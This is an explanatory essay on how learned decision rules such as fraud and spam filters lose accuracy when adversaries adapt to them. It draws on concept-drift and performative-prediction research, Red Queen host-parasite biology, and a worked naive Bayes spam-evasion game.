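# Why learned rules degrade when adversaries adapt to them

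## How a learned rule goes out of date

A learned rule is any decision procedure fitted to past data, such as a spam filter, a malware detector or a written list of warning signs that an AI agent checks before it acts. These rules tend to become less accurate over time even if nobody changes them, a loss called staleness. Some of this loss comes from changes in the world that are unrelated to the rule, and some can come from people changing their behavior in response to it.

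Suppose a bank screens payment messages for fraud. Its engineers find that the word "refund" appeared far more often in last year's fraudulent messages than in honest ones, so they set a filter to flag it. The filter works for a few weeks, until the fraudsters work out why their messages are being rejected and write "reimbursement" instead. The filter has not changed, but the word "refund" no longer identifies their messages.

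The bank's past cases behave like draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), where x is the content of a message and y the correct answer, fraud or honest. Fitting a rule means choosing a function f that takes x and returns a guess at y, and choosing it because its guesses were good on those cases. Its accuracy is

accuracy(f, P) = the probability that f(x) = y, for (x, y) drawn from P

and a test on held-back cases estimates exactly that. P stands in the formula beside f. If the world moves from P to some P′, the old test result describes a quantity that the bank no longer faces, although f has not changed by a single character. The damage does have a ceiling: the two accuracies cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between P and P′, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. So a small change in the data does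 small harm. Beyond that the old test guarantees nothing.

### Precision, recall and F1 over two months

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive each month, 100 of them fraudulent. In the first month the filter flags 100 messages, of which 80 are fraudulent and 20 come from honest customers. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are fraudulent, 80/100 = 0.80. Recall is the share of fraudulent messages that the filter flags, also 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

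By month two, most of the fraudsters have stopped using the word. The filter flags 30 frauds and the same 20 honest messages, so precision is 30/50 = 0.60, recall is 30/100 = 0.30 and F1 is 0.40. Accuracy falls only from 96% to 91%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 90%.

A fall in F1 is weak evidence about its cause, because F1 can also fall while everybody behaves as before. If fraud halved to 50 cases a month, the filter would still catch four in five of them, or 40 cases, but it would also still raise about 21 false alarms. Precision would fall to 0.66 and F1 to 0.72.

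### Drift and its causes

Concept drift is any change over time in the data a rule is applied to, or in the link between inputs and correct answers. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) writes it as Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ₊δ(x, y) for some δ > 0, where x is the input and y is the correct answer. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), either factor can change. If only P(x) changes, the right answer for each input stays the same, and researchers call this virtual drift or covariate shift. This happens when a car detector trained on photographs from sunny days is used in snow. If P(y | x) changes, the same input calls for a different answer, which is called real drift. For example, the same dose of a drug has less effect on a patient who has become resistant to it.

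Drift also varies in timing. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes abrupt change from gradual change, in which old and new data mix for a while, and from recurring change, such as the seasons. It adds that the connection between real drift and a model's losses is loose and depends heavily on the kind of model. For example, honest customers could change their spelling, their grammar and the size of their payments without making the word filter less accurate, as long as "refund" kept its meaning.

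The fraudsters who gave up "refund" are a different matter, because they moved in response to the filter. The distribution at the next step then depends on the rule in force now:

Pₜ₊₁ = D(Pₜ, fₜ)

where D stands for whatever process turns today's data and today's rule into tomorrow's data. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, use a formula of this kind to separate performative drift, which a deployed model's predictions induce, from intrinsic drift, which has any other source.

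Performative drift has no statistical signature of its own. Between the two months in the example, the share of messages containing the word fell from 10% to 5%, the chance that such a message is fraud fell from 80% to 60%, and the chance that a message without the word is fraud rose from 2.2% to 7.4%, so P(x) and P(y | x) both changed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift and customers' holiday spending as real drift, a division that seems too neat given numbers like these. Barboza and colleagues point out more generally that changes with different causes can look identical in P(x, y) even though they call for different remedies.

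Not every response to a learned rule is hostile. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the founding work on predictions that influence what they predict, describes a bank that predicts a default, charges the applicant more interest because of it, and so makes the default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives an example of the opposite effect, in which a high risk score at a hospital prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission, so a useful score looks wrong. Adversarial drift is the narrower case in which someone responds to the rule in order to defeat it. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), this drift changes only the malicious class, depends on the deployed classifier, and always aims to subvert that classifier. Restricting it to the malicious class is probably too strict,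 because an honest customer whose payment bounced will also avoid the word "refund".

### Would the rule have decayed anyway?

To identify adversarial drift, we can ask whether the rule would have decayed if nobody had deployed it. Let Pₜ₊₁ be the distribution that arose after the bank deployed f, and Qₜ₊₁ the one that would have arisen if the bank had fitted f but never deployed it. The accuracy lost because people responded to the rule is accuracy(f, Qₜ₊₁) − accuracy(f, Pₜ₊₁). Perdomo and colleagues suggest the same causal interpretation when they treat the data that follow a deployment as the result of an intervention that sets the model.

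Another explanation for a falling score involves no change in the world at all. A rule fitted to a finite sample picks up some coincidences of that sample, so it scores better there than on fresh data from the very same P. This is overfitting, and from outside it looks like decay, because the score drops as soon as the rule meets new cases. The whole fall then splits into three parts:

training score − later score = overfitting + background drift + response

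Suppose the filter caught 85% of the frauds in its training cases, 80% in its first month of use and 30% in its second. Even if it had never been deployed, changes in slang would have lowered its catch rate to 70% by the second month. Of the 55 percentage points lost, 5 are due to overfitting, 10 to this background drift and 40 to fraudsters adapting to the filter.

Nobody observes the 70%. The bank could run the filter without acting on its flags, but then the filter would stop no fraud, and the comparison would end on the day it went live. Comparing scores from before and after that day is also inconclusive, because other things change in the meantime. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes a practical need for methods that can distinguish fraudsters' gradual drift from the sudden drift caused by changes to the shopping platform. *Counterfactual Model Testing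 Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that faults in the pipeline that feeds data to the model can produce the same shift as a real change in the population.

Gower-Winter and colleagues try to get around the problem by experiment. Their method assigns predictions in a fixed pattern instead of using the model's. Inputs in one region get one label, inputs in the neighbouring region get the other, and the labels swap after a set number of cases. If the density of cases in a region then changes with its label, the predictions are shaping the data. In simulations without such feedback, the method raised a false alarm in 0 to 20% of runs. But it requires deliberately wrong predictions for some cases, which banks will dislike, and it failed on a credit-card data set in which only 0.172% of cases were positive. Gower-Winter and colleagues also had to add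 the feedback to their data themselves because they had no real data set with known cases of it.

The nearest thing to an observed counterfactual comes from finance. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 variables that academic studies had proposed as predictors of stock returns. For each variable, they tracked a portfolio that bought the stocks it predicted would do best and sold those it predicted would do worst. They compared returns in three periods: the years used in the original study, the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and the time after publication. The average return was 0.582% a month in the original sample, 26% lower in the gap, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on overfitting, because some traders probably learn of a predictor before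 publication and their trading adds to the fall. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who acted on the published research, and treat that figure as a lower bound on the effect of publication. These traders' buying and selling removes the mispricing that the rule depends on, even though they aren't trying to defeat the rule.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, complicate this reading. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios mechanically, kept those that looked statistically significant in the same sample periods, and compared them with about 200 published predictors. Published predictors kept 53% of their returns after the sample ended, and the mined ratios kept 51%. The mined ratios decayed about as much even though no article had pointed traders to them specifically. Mechanical search may overfit more,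 which would hide a weaker response from traders to the mined ratios. The mined ratios also cluster around the themes of the published ones, such as investment and share issuance, so traders may have found them through the published research. The 32 points remain a plausible estimate of traders' response, but they may also include other effects.

### Rules in weights and stored rules

Most modern classifiers store what they have learned in weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. An engineer updates the weights by retraining the model on new examples, which can also change its output on inputs unrelated to the fault being corrected. A stored rule is a piece of text or a signature kept outside the weights, which the system looks up when needed. Someone can add or delete one rule without changing the others.

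In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) define a rule as a conjunction of conditions, each consisting of a feature, a comparison and a threshold. An example would be "the message contains 'refund' and the amount exceeds 500". A rule's coverage is the share of samples that satisfy all its conditions. Adding conditions can never increase a rule's coverage, which keeps false alarms down but makes the rule brittle, because an evader has to break only one condition to escape it. By contrast, a model that adds up small contributions from thousands of words loses only one contribution when a word disappears. The coverage of a plain-language rule such as "be suspicious of anyone who wants a payment kept secret" is harder to determine, because it depends on how the reader, human or language model, interprets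 the rule.

People can also inspect stored rules by reading them, whereas weights mostly have to be tested on examples. Kalný and colleagues used this to look for drift by training decision trees on successive periods of malware data, then extracting and comparing the rules. With two-month periods, one measure of change in the features the rules relied on tracked later changes in accuracy, at least weakly, for every pair of malware families they tried, though no single method did best on all pairs. Their rules came from trained classifiers, so the distinction between weights and stored rules is about a rule's form, not how it was produced.

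### Retraining, late labels and false alarms

The usual remedy for staleness is to retrain the rule on newer data. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compare never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a detector reports drift. In their experiments, retraining only after reported drift was nearly as accurate as regular retraining and required far fewer new models. A new model can still be worse than the old one, and *TRACE* (2026) provides a method for separating how much of the change in error after a replacement comes from the shift in the data, instability in the retraining, and overfitting. When the data respond to the model, the retrained model changes the data again and soon needs retraining itself, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

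Retraining of this kind needs labels, which arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a real system, 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while the large majority took up to a week or ten days. A fraudster who rewrites his messages every three days stays ahead of a bank that learns from week-old labels, however good the bank's algorithm is. In consumer credit, the delay is 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). In every experiment in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell further as the delay grew, gradually on some data sets and suddenly on others.

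Delayed labels can make a drift detector harmful. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes a simulation on Android malware in which each sample's label reached the learner a set number of days late. The detector improved the detection rate considerably when labels were prompt, but when they were late the learner did worse with the detector than without it, because the data for retraining was already out of date by the time the alarm came.

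Some labels never arrive. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was honest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay. A delay unrelated to the model or the label only makes the performance estimate lag, but feedback that depends on the model's own decisions biases the estimate. Monitoring without labels can, on its own, detect only change in P(x). In the example, the bank would see at once that "refund" had become half as common, but it could not tell from that whether fraudsters or honest customers had stopped writing it.

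Updating the filter also does harm, much of it to honest customers. Suppose the bank adds "reimbursement" to the filter in month two, and this catches 50 more frauds but also flags 60 more honest messages. Recall returns to its starting value of 0.80, but precision falls to 80/160 = 0.50, F1 is 0.62, and the share of honest messages that the filter blocks rises from 2.2% to 8.9%. Someone who looked only at recall would conclude that the bank had caught up. False positives also erode trust. Berruz Chungata and colleagues observe that even a fairly small rate of them can lead users to ignore warnings altogether.

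The fraudsters will answer the new filter too. Evolutionary biologists have long studied processes of this kind, in which each side must keep changing merely to hold its place, under the name of the Red Queen hypothesis. For learned rules, Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put the two sources of drift into one formula,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

in which θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the data that arise in response to it, Pₜ is data that would have come anyway, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. They prove that repeated retraining tracks the moving target well if the response to each change in the model is mild enough and the outside world moves slowly. Their D(θ) is fixed, however: the same model always provokes the same response, while a fraudster may find a new trick against an old filter. To keep pace with such an opponent, a rule would have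 to hold its recall from round to round without blocking ever more honest people. Under what conditions does updating achieve that?

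## The Red Queen hypothesis and its tests on hosts and parasites

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973. It holds that a species must keep evolving to survive because the species around it keep evolving too. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place. Van Valen wanted to explain a pattern in fossils, but many later tests use hosts and their parasites, some of which evolve fast enough for researchers to watch both change.

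### A straight line in the fossil record

*Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* reports that Van Valen set out to show that a lineage (a species, genus or family) becomes more likely to die out as it ages, but found that it does not. In his data on the lifespans of 25,000 lineages, young and old lineages with a similar way of life appeared equally likely to go extinct in the next million years. He called this the law of constant extinction.

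Let N(t) be the number of lineages that reach age t. If each faces the same risk at every age, then

N(t) = N₀ e^(−at), and so ln N(t) = ln N₀ − at

where N₀ is the number at the start and a is the extinction rate. A plot of ln N(t) against age is then a straight line with slope −a. If old lineages were frailer, the line would steepen with age, as it does for human beings, and if they were safer it would flatten out. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, compares the straight line to the decay of unstable isotopes and the lengths of phone calls, which have no memory of how long they have already lasted.

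One of Van Valen's plots shows families of brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that 180 families lasted at least 10 million years and four lasted more than 250 million. A straight line through these two points gives a = ln(180/4)/240, or about 0.016 per million years. At that rate, half of the families alive at any age would be gone 44 million years later. A family that had already lasted 200 million years would last another 63 million on average, the same as a new one.

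Old lineages are no safer from extinction than young ones, which is odd if natural selection makes lineages better adapted. Van Valen proposed that their rivals improve at the same time and cancel the gain. He treated evolution as a zero-sum game, in which resources are limited and one species gains only at the expense of others. A faster predator makes life harder for its prey even if the climate stays the same. Van Valen's *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* later measured fitness by the energy available for expansion and criticized the usual count of offspring.

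The argument is weakest where it infers competition from the straight line. Radioactive decay also follows a straight line, though isotopes have no competitors. A constant extinction risk shows that age brings no net protection, but it doesn't show whether competitors cancelled the gains or there were no gains to cancel.

### Objections to the law

The Digital Atlas objects that extinction rates have varied enormously, most obviously in the mass extinctions. This conflicts more with the law's name than with its content, since the risk can rise for all lineages in a bad period and still be equal for young and old ones. Van Valen (1979), in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, accepted that rates vary over time and argued that the variation could average out over many overlapping lifespans. But during mass extinctions, the risk may also depend on a lineage's age. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific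 insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that older insect lineages were more likely to disappear during the extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, but found no effect of age in the calmer periods before and after it.

A straight line can also hide large differences between lineages. Suppose half of the lineages die off at 10% per interval and the other half at 30%. Together they lose 20% in the first interval but only 14% in the sixth, because by then most of the higher-risk lineages are gone. The line flattens, although no lineage has become less likely to die off. In Van Valen's own simulations, this bend was hard to detect when two equally numerous sets of lineages had extinction rates that differed less than about threefold.

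With enough data, the bend does appear. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large compendium of marine genera in which older genera survive extinction events more often than younger ones, contrary to the law. The paper's model gives each genus a fixed toughness at its origin. At each event, it removes as many genera as the real record lost, and which ones it removes depends on both toughness and luck. With one fitted parameter, the strength of luck, the model explained 64% of the variance in survival. Letting toughness change with age barely improved the fit. The same bias can mislead anyone who judges stored rules by how long they have lasted, because a rule that still works after five years may have been robust from the start.

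Results for other groups are mixed. Žliobaitė found convincingly straight lines for species in the six largest orders of mammals, but Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers used 20,000 fossils to refute the law for sharks and rays. The law is probably a fair approximation only for some groups in quiet times.

Confirming or refuting the law would not settle the hypothesis. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, points out that species could be locked in constant competition and young species could still die out faster, for instance because they occupy a small area. The hypothesis needs a different kind of test because it is compatible with extinction risk that stays constant or changes as a species ages.

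### The Court Jester

Under the rival view, which Anthony Barnosky named the Court Jester hypothesis, species evolve or die out mainly in response to physical changes such as climate shifts, moving continents and meteor impacts. The name refers to the unpredictable entertainer at a royal court, because these changes come at irregular intervals. The Digital Atlas supports this view, noting that lions and hyenas have shared parts of Africa for roughly three million years, often killing one another, without any significant change in the form of either. It also cites fossil studies in which one group rarely, if ever, drove another to extinction.

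In the terms used for the bank's filter, the Court Jester corresponds to background drift and the Red Queen to response. The two are as hard to separate in fossils as in fraud data. The results also depend on the scale of the study. *Late Cretaceous ammonoids show that drivers of diversification are regionally heterogeneous* reports that new species of ammonoids, shelled relatives of squid, arose more slowly where there were already many species, a sign of competition. This effect was strongest in small regions and almost vanished in large ones. Pooling large regions can hide the Court Jester too. An abstract quoted in Discover's *The Court Jester and the averaging fallacy* warns that a change in climate can have opposite effects in different places that cancel in the average.

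### Escalation and fluctuating selection

Hosts and parasites allow a more direct test, because researchers can put them together and count infections. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work and distinguishes several ways such pairs evolve.

In escalation, the outcome depends on which side's trait is stronger. Some newts carry a toxin, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Newts with more toxin are better protected, and snakes with more resistance can eat more of them, so both traits tend to increase until a further increase does more harm than good or one side dies out.

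In fluctuating selection, each type of parasite can infect only the types of host it matches, so the parasites best able to infect the most common hosts leave the most offspring. Rare hosts escape infection, multiply until they are common, and then lose their advantage. Neither side becomes more capable overall, and types that have nearly vanished can return. Brockhurst and colleagues add a third mode, the chase, in which victims evolve new traits to escape a match and their exploiters evolve to follow them. The fraudsters' switch from "refund" to "reimbursement" resembles a chase at first, but would become fluctuation if they later switched back.

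### A cycle with two types

Suppose a host comes in two types, H1 and H2, and its parasite in two types, P1 and P2. P1 can infect only H1, and P2 only H2. *Uncovering the Genomic Basis of Infection Through Co-genomic Sequencing* describes models of this sort, in which the parasites' success depends on how common the matching hosts are. Each host meets one parasite per generation. An infected host leaves half as many offspring as a healthy one, and a parasite that infects its host leaves twice as many as one that fails. If h is the share of H1 among hosts and p the share of P1 among parasites, the shares h′ and p′ in the next generation follow from

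h′/(1 − h′) = h/(1 − h) × (2 − p)/(1 + p)

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × (1 + h)/(2 − h)

Let 80% of the hosts be H1 at the start, and let the parasites be evenly split.

| Generation | H1 among hosts | P1 among parasites | Hosts infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| 6 | 43% | 85% | 45% |
| 9 | 16% | 75% | 33% |
| 12 | 10% | 39% | 58% |
| 15 | 21% | 12% | 72% |
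| 18 | 59% | 6% | 42% |
| 21 | 89% | 14% | 21% |
| 24 | 96% | 47% | 48% |

P1 spreads while H1 is common and keeps spreading after H1 begins to decline, until it peaks in generation 6, when most hosts are already H2. The mix of parasites reflects the hosts that their ancestors met, so it lags behind the mix of hosts by about six generations, a quarter of the cycle. The share of infected hosts swings between roughly a fifth and three quarters, with no lasting trend. It falls from generation 3 to generation 9, so an observer who watched only those generations would conclude that the hosts were winning.

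The swings grow over time in this simple model, and H1's second peak is higher than its first. In a small population one type would eventually disappear, and only mutation or migration could bring it back. With more types, the order in which they become common also becomes irregular. *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system* (Rabajante, Tubay and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations in which one host type took over from another in one period and gave way to a different type in the next, so no one could predict the next common type from the last one.

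### Time-shift tests

A time-shift test sets one side against past, present and future versions of the other. In the model, the parasites of generation 6 would infect 71% of the hosts from generation 0, 45% from their own generation, 22% from generation 12, 56% from generation 18 and 83% from generation 24. The last two figures are higher because H1 has returned by then. Under pure escalation, parasites beat old hosts and lose to new ones, so the figure would never rise again. A test that covers less than half a cycle can therefore make fluctuation look like escalation.

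Researchers can rarely test living hosts against parasites from other periods. Decaestecker and colleagues (2007), in *Host-parasite Red Queen dynamics archived in pond sediment*, did so by reviving water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) and a bacterium that infects them (*Pasteuria ramosa*) from dated layers of pond sediment. They then exposed the water fleas to bacteria from different layers. The results were consistent with fluctuating selection in which rare types have an advantage. This is stronger evidence than a survivorship curve because it compares how hosts and parasites performed against each other. However, the hosts may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the parasite, such as a warmer pond, and those changes could affect how easily they become infected.

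*Environmental variation causes different (co) evolutionary routes to the same adaptive destination* describes a later experiment in which researchers stocked twenty outdoor ponds with the same set of water flea genotypes and with bacteria from the same diverse population. They mixed the water in half of the ponds and left all of them exposed to natural variation. At the end of the epidemic, they collected bacteria from the ponds and exposed a test set of hosts to these and to the ancestral bacteria. The parasite populations had reached the same adaptive outcome by different evolutionary routes. Because all the ponds started with the same populations, the researchers could compare evolution under different conditions, which a single pond's sediment does not allow.

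The water flea suits the hypothesis unusually well. *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen* (Auld, Hall and Duffy, 2012) lists two conditions for the cycle: infection must depend on the exact combination of host and parasite genotypes, and it must seriously harm the host. A related North American water flea met both conditions, but it was also infected by a yeast that was more common than the bacterium, and resistance to one was not correlated with resistance to the other. Auld and colleagues suggest that selection by the yeast might undermine the cycle. Similarly, when a filter faces several unrelated kinds of fraud, changes aimed at the most common kind could outweigh the response to the rest.

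### Sex as a way of keeping pace

Biologists have also used the Red Queen hypothesis to explain why most complex organisms reproduce sexually. Asexual females produce no males, so all else being equal they should multiply faster than sexual females and replace them. But an asexual mother's offspring share her genotype, so a successful clone becomes a large, uniform target for parasites. *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* explains that sex recombines existing genes into new forms of resistance, which may let hosts keep up with evolving parasites. Observations of a freshwater snail, *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, fit this account. Clones that were plentiful at the start of a long study became more susceptible to parasites and then declined, while the sexual snails stayed much more stable.

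Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Running with the Red Queen*, tested the idea in the laboratory on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which can mate or fertilize itself. They genetically altered the worms so that some populations always mated, some always fertilized themselves and some did both. They then exposed the worms to a harmful bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, which co-evolved with them in some treatments and stayed fixed in others. Comparing the two separated the effect of meeting a dangerous bacterium from the effect of meeting one that evolves in response. In more than 70 evolution experiments, the co-evolving bacteria soon drove the self-fertilizing populations extinct, while populations that mated kept pace.

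This laboratory result comes close to showing that a host can keep up by adapting if it produces enough new variation, and that the same host fails without it. It is less clear how often the result applies outside the laboratory, because wild *C. elegans* mostly fertilizes itself and mates with others only about 1% of the time.

### When escalation gives way

Escalation can give way to fluctuation in the same pair of species. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it, phage phi-2. At first the bacteria became resistant to more and more viruses, and the viruses became able to infect more and more bacteria. After a prolonged period, new types of bacteria and virus still replaced old ones, but they resisted or infected different opponents rather than a wider range of them.

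The likely reason is that resistance handicaps bacteria in other ways, and as these handicaps added up, the population responded less and less to selection for more resistance. The effect of the environment supports this explanation. In a nutrient-rich liquid the two species escalated, but in soil, where food is scarce and resistance is a greater handicap, they fluctuated from the start.

### The life-dinner asymmetry

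The two sides of a contest may also have different amounts at stake. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in 1979, after a saying attributed to Aesop that the rabbit runs for its life but the fox only for its dinner. A slight gain in speed might change the outcome of one chase in a hundred. A rabbit that loses that chase will never breed again, whereas a fox that loses it misses one meal and can still breed next spring. Selection for speed is therefore stronger on rabbits than on foxes.

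Brockhurst and colleagues expect this imbalance to limit Red Queen dynamics between many predators and their prey, because the predators are under little selection to keep up. They think most hosts and parasites are more evenly matched, which helps explain why research has concentrated on hosts and parasites. Predators of dangerous prey are an exception, because a snake that attacks a highly toxic newt, for example, also risks its life.

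It is less clear whether the bank or the fraudster corresponds to the rabbit. A fraudster who lives on stolen payments loses his income if the filter stops everything, while the bank can write off its losses. But he loses almost nothing when a single message is blocked, and he can send another thousand. The loss from a failed attempt probably matters more here than the gain from a successful one.

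### How far the comparison with learned rules goes

Some of the biology also applies to fraud filters. If the bank retrains its filter only on the last three months of messages, and nobody has used "refund" in a fraud for a year, the new filter may stop flagging the word. Fraudsters can then use it again, as H1 came back in the model. Researchers have looked for this kind of cycling among computer programs evolved to fight each other, and theorists have found it in learning algorithms. A stricter filter also blocks honest messages, a drawback comparable to those the bacteria faced. A bank that cannot tolerate more false alarms will have to stop making its filter stricter, even if the fraud continues.

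Attackers can adapt faster than parasites. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and most don't, but a fraudster whose message bounces can guess why, try three alternatives in an afternoon and plan several steps ahead. A useful mutation also generally takes generations to spread, because it does so through carriers leaving more offspring, while fraudsters can copy a trick the day it is posted on a forum. Publications help attackers too, much as academic papers appear to have helped the traders McLean and Pontiff studied. These advantages shorten the attackers' lag, so the six generations in the model are a poor estimate of how long a new filter will last.

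Defenders have advantages that no host population has. Hosts adapt because susceptible ones leave fewer offspring, and their only record of past parasites is the rare host types that happen to survive. A bank can deliberately retrain its fraud filter, keep records of every fraud it has caught, and reject any new filter that misses the old ones. It can also pay people to attack the filter before fraudsters do. These measures cost money and may cause false alarms, but they could prevent the simplest kind of cycling, in which an old attack works again only because the defender has forgotten it.

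A company that stores dated messages and dated copies of its filters can run its own time-shift test, far more cheaply than biologists can revive water fleas. If an old filter does worse on later frauds but just as well on later honest messages, the fraudsters have probably been adapting. The test is limited because a stored message shows only what its sender wrote against the filter in use that day, and he would have written something else against a different filter. The biological version shares this limit only in part, since a revived parasite can attack any host it is exposed to.

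## Spam filters and the senders who rewrite for them

Email spam suits time-shift tests because archives hold millions of dated spam messages and researchers can still run old versions of SpamAssassin, a free filter whose developers have revised its rules many times. Theorists have also studied the contest between spammers and filters, starting with naive Bayes, the standard method in early spam filters.

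### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known honest mail, and turns the two frequencies into a weight:

weight(word) = ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | honest)]

Words with positive weights are evidence of spam, and words with negative weights are evidence of honest mail. Suppose a filter has learned these weights:

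| Word | Spam containing it | Honest mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 0.4% | +3.9 |
| cheap | 15% | 3% | +1.6 |
| order | 12% | 6% | +0.7 |
| Thursday | 1.5% | 4.5% | −1.1 |
| attached | 2% | 8% | −1.4 |
| meeting | 1% | 5% | −1.6 |

To score a message, the filter adds the weights of its words to the logarithm of the overall odds that a message is spam. If half of all mail is spam, that logarithm is zero. If we also ignore the slight evidence from absent words, a message with "cheap", "pills" and "order" scores 1.6 + 3.9 + 0.7 = 6.2, which means odds of about 500 to 1 that it is spam. The sum is exact only if words occur independently within spam and within honest mail. They don't, since "cheap" and "pills" tend to appear together, but the method often works well anyway.

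The threshold for blocking depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the mail provider assigns a value of 1 to a correct decision, −1 to letting a spam message through, and −100 to blocking an honest one. Blocking is then the better choice only if the odds of spam exceed (1 + 100)/(1 + 1) = 50.5, which corresponds to a score of 3.9. The message about cheap pills is well above that, so the filter blocks it.

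### Changing the message at a cost

The sender has to lower the score by 2.3. Deleting "pills" would be enough, but then nobody would know what he was selling. He does better by adding "meeting" and "attached" at the bottom in white text, which lowers the score to 3.2 and gets the message through. If he gains 20 from a delivered message and loses 1 for each added word, his net gain is 18.

Other spammers copy him, and the provider retrains the filter. "Meeting" now appears in 10% of spam and "attached" in 16%, twice their rates in honest mail, so each word has a weight of +0.7. The doctored message scores 7.6 and the filter blocks it. However, the score of an honest message containing "cheap", "order", "meeting" and "attached" has risen from −0.7 to 3.7, just below the threshold.

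The spammer now needs other innocent words, and the best ones no longer work. The remaining words, such as "Thursday", are weaker, so he needs three where two were enough before. This cost limits evasion, because he stops when the cheapest disguise that works costs more than a delivered message is worth.

### Dalvi and colleagues' game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave an early formal treatment of this exchange as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They noted that existing methods for concept drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself. In their model, the sender gains ΔU when a spam gets through and pays W(x, x′) to change message x into x′. His best response is

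A(x) = the cheapest x′ that the filter lets through, if W(x, x′) < ΔU; otherwise x

where x is a spam that the filter would block. In general, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly, but rounding the scores makes it quick. If all he can do is add words at the same price each, he simply adds the most innocent-looking ones first.

The filter's best response is to work backwards from this. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that the sender would have turned into x′:

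P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

The message with "meeting" and "attached" is rare in the training spam, but the filter can compute that a spammer starting from "cheap pills order" would have produced it. It therefore gives the disguised message the original's full probability of occurring in spam. The disguised message's probability of occurring in legitimate mail does not change, because the model assumes that legitimate senders do not rewrite their mail.

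Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated sender scored 20 for each delivered spam and could add words at a penalty of 1 each, add words at a penalty of 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms at a penalty of 1 each. The table shows how many spams got through when the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam.

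| Sender's change | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam cut the ordinary filter's recall from 80% to zero, and a filter that anticipated the additions restored it completely. Swapping in synonyms hurt the ordinary filter less, probably because many words have few synonyms, but the filter that anticipated the swaps caught only 66% of these spams.

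Dalvi and colleagues also trained a filter on the linguistics list and tested it on a second collection, in which the legitimate mail was about conferences and jobs. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection. In these experiments, then, nearly all the damage came from the sender's response rather than from a change of subject. But the sender was a program with perfect information, so the size of its advantage is weak evidence of how much real spammers would gain.

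The filter that expected changes regained recall without blocking more honest mail. It blocked no honest messages when the sender added words, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A calculating spammer would hardly ever send obvious spam unaltered, so the filter's formula treats a message that looks like plain spam as probably honest. The same formula would let through an undisguised "cheap pills order" from a lazy spammer. Such spammers exist in real mail but were not included in the experiments.

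### Repeated rounds

In the first exchange, each side makes one move. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the version where the sender adds words for about a dozen rounds. In each round, the sender trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and used it to choose which words to add. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Instead, the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

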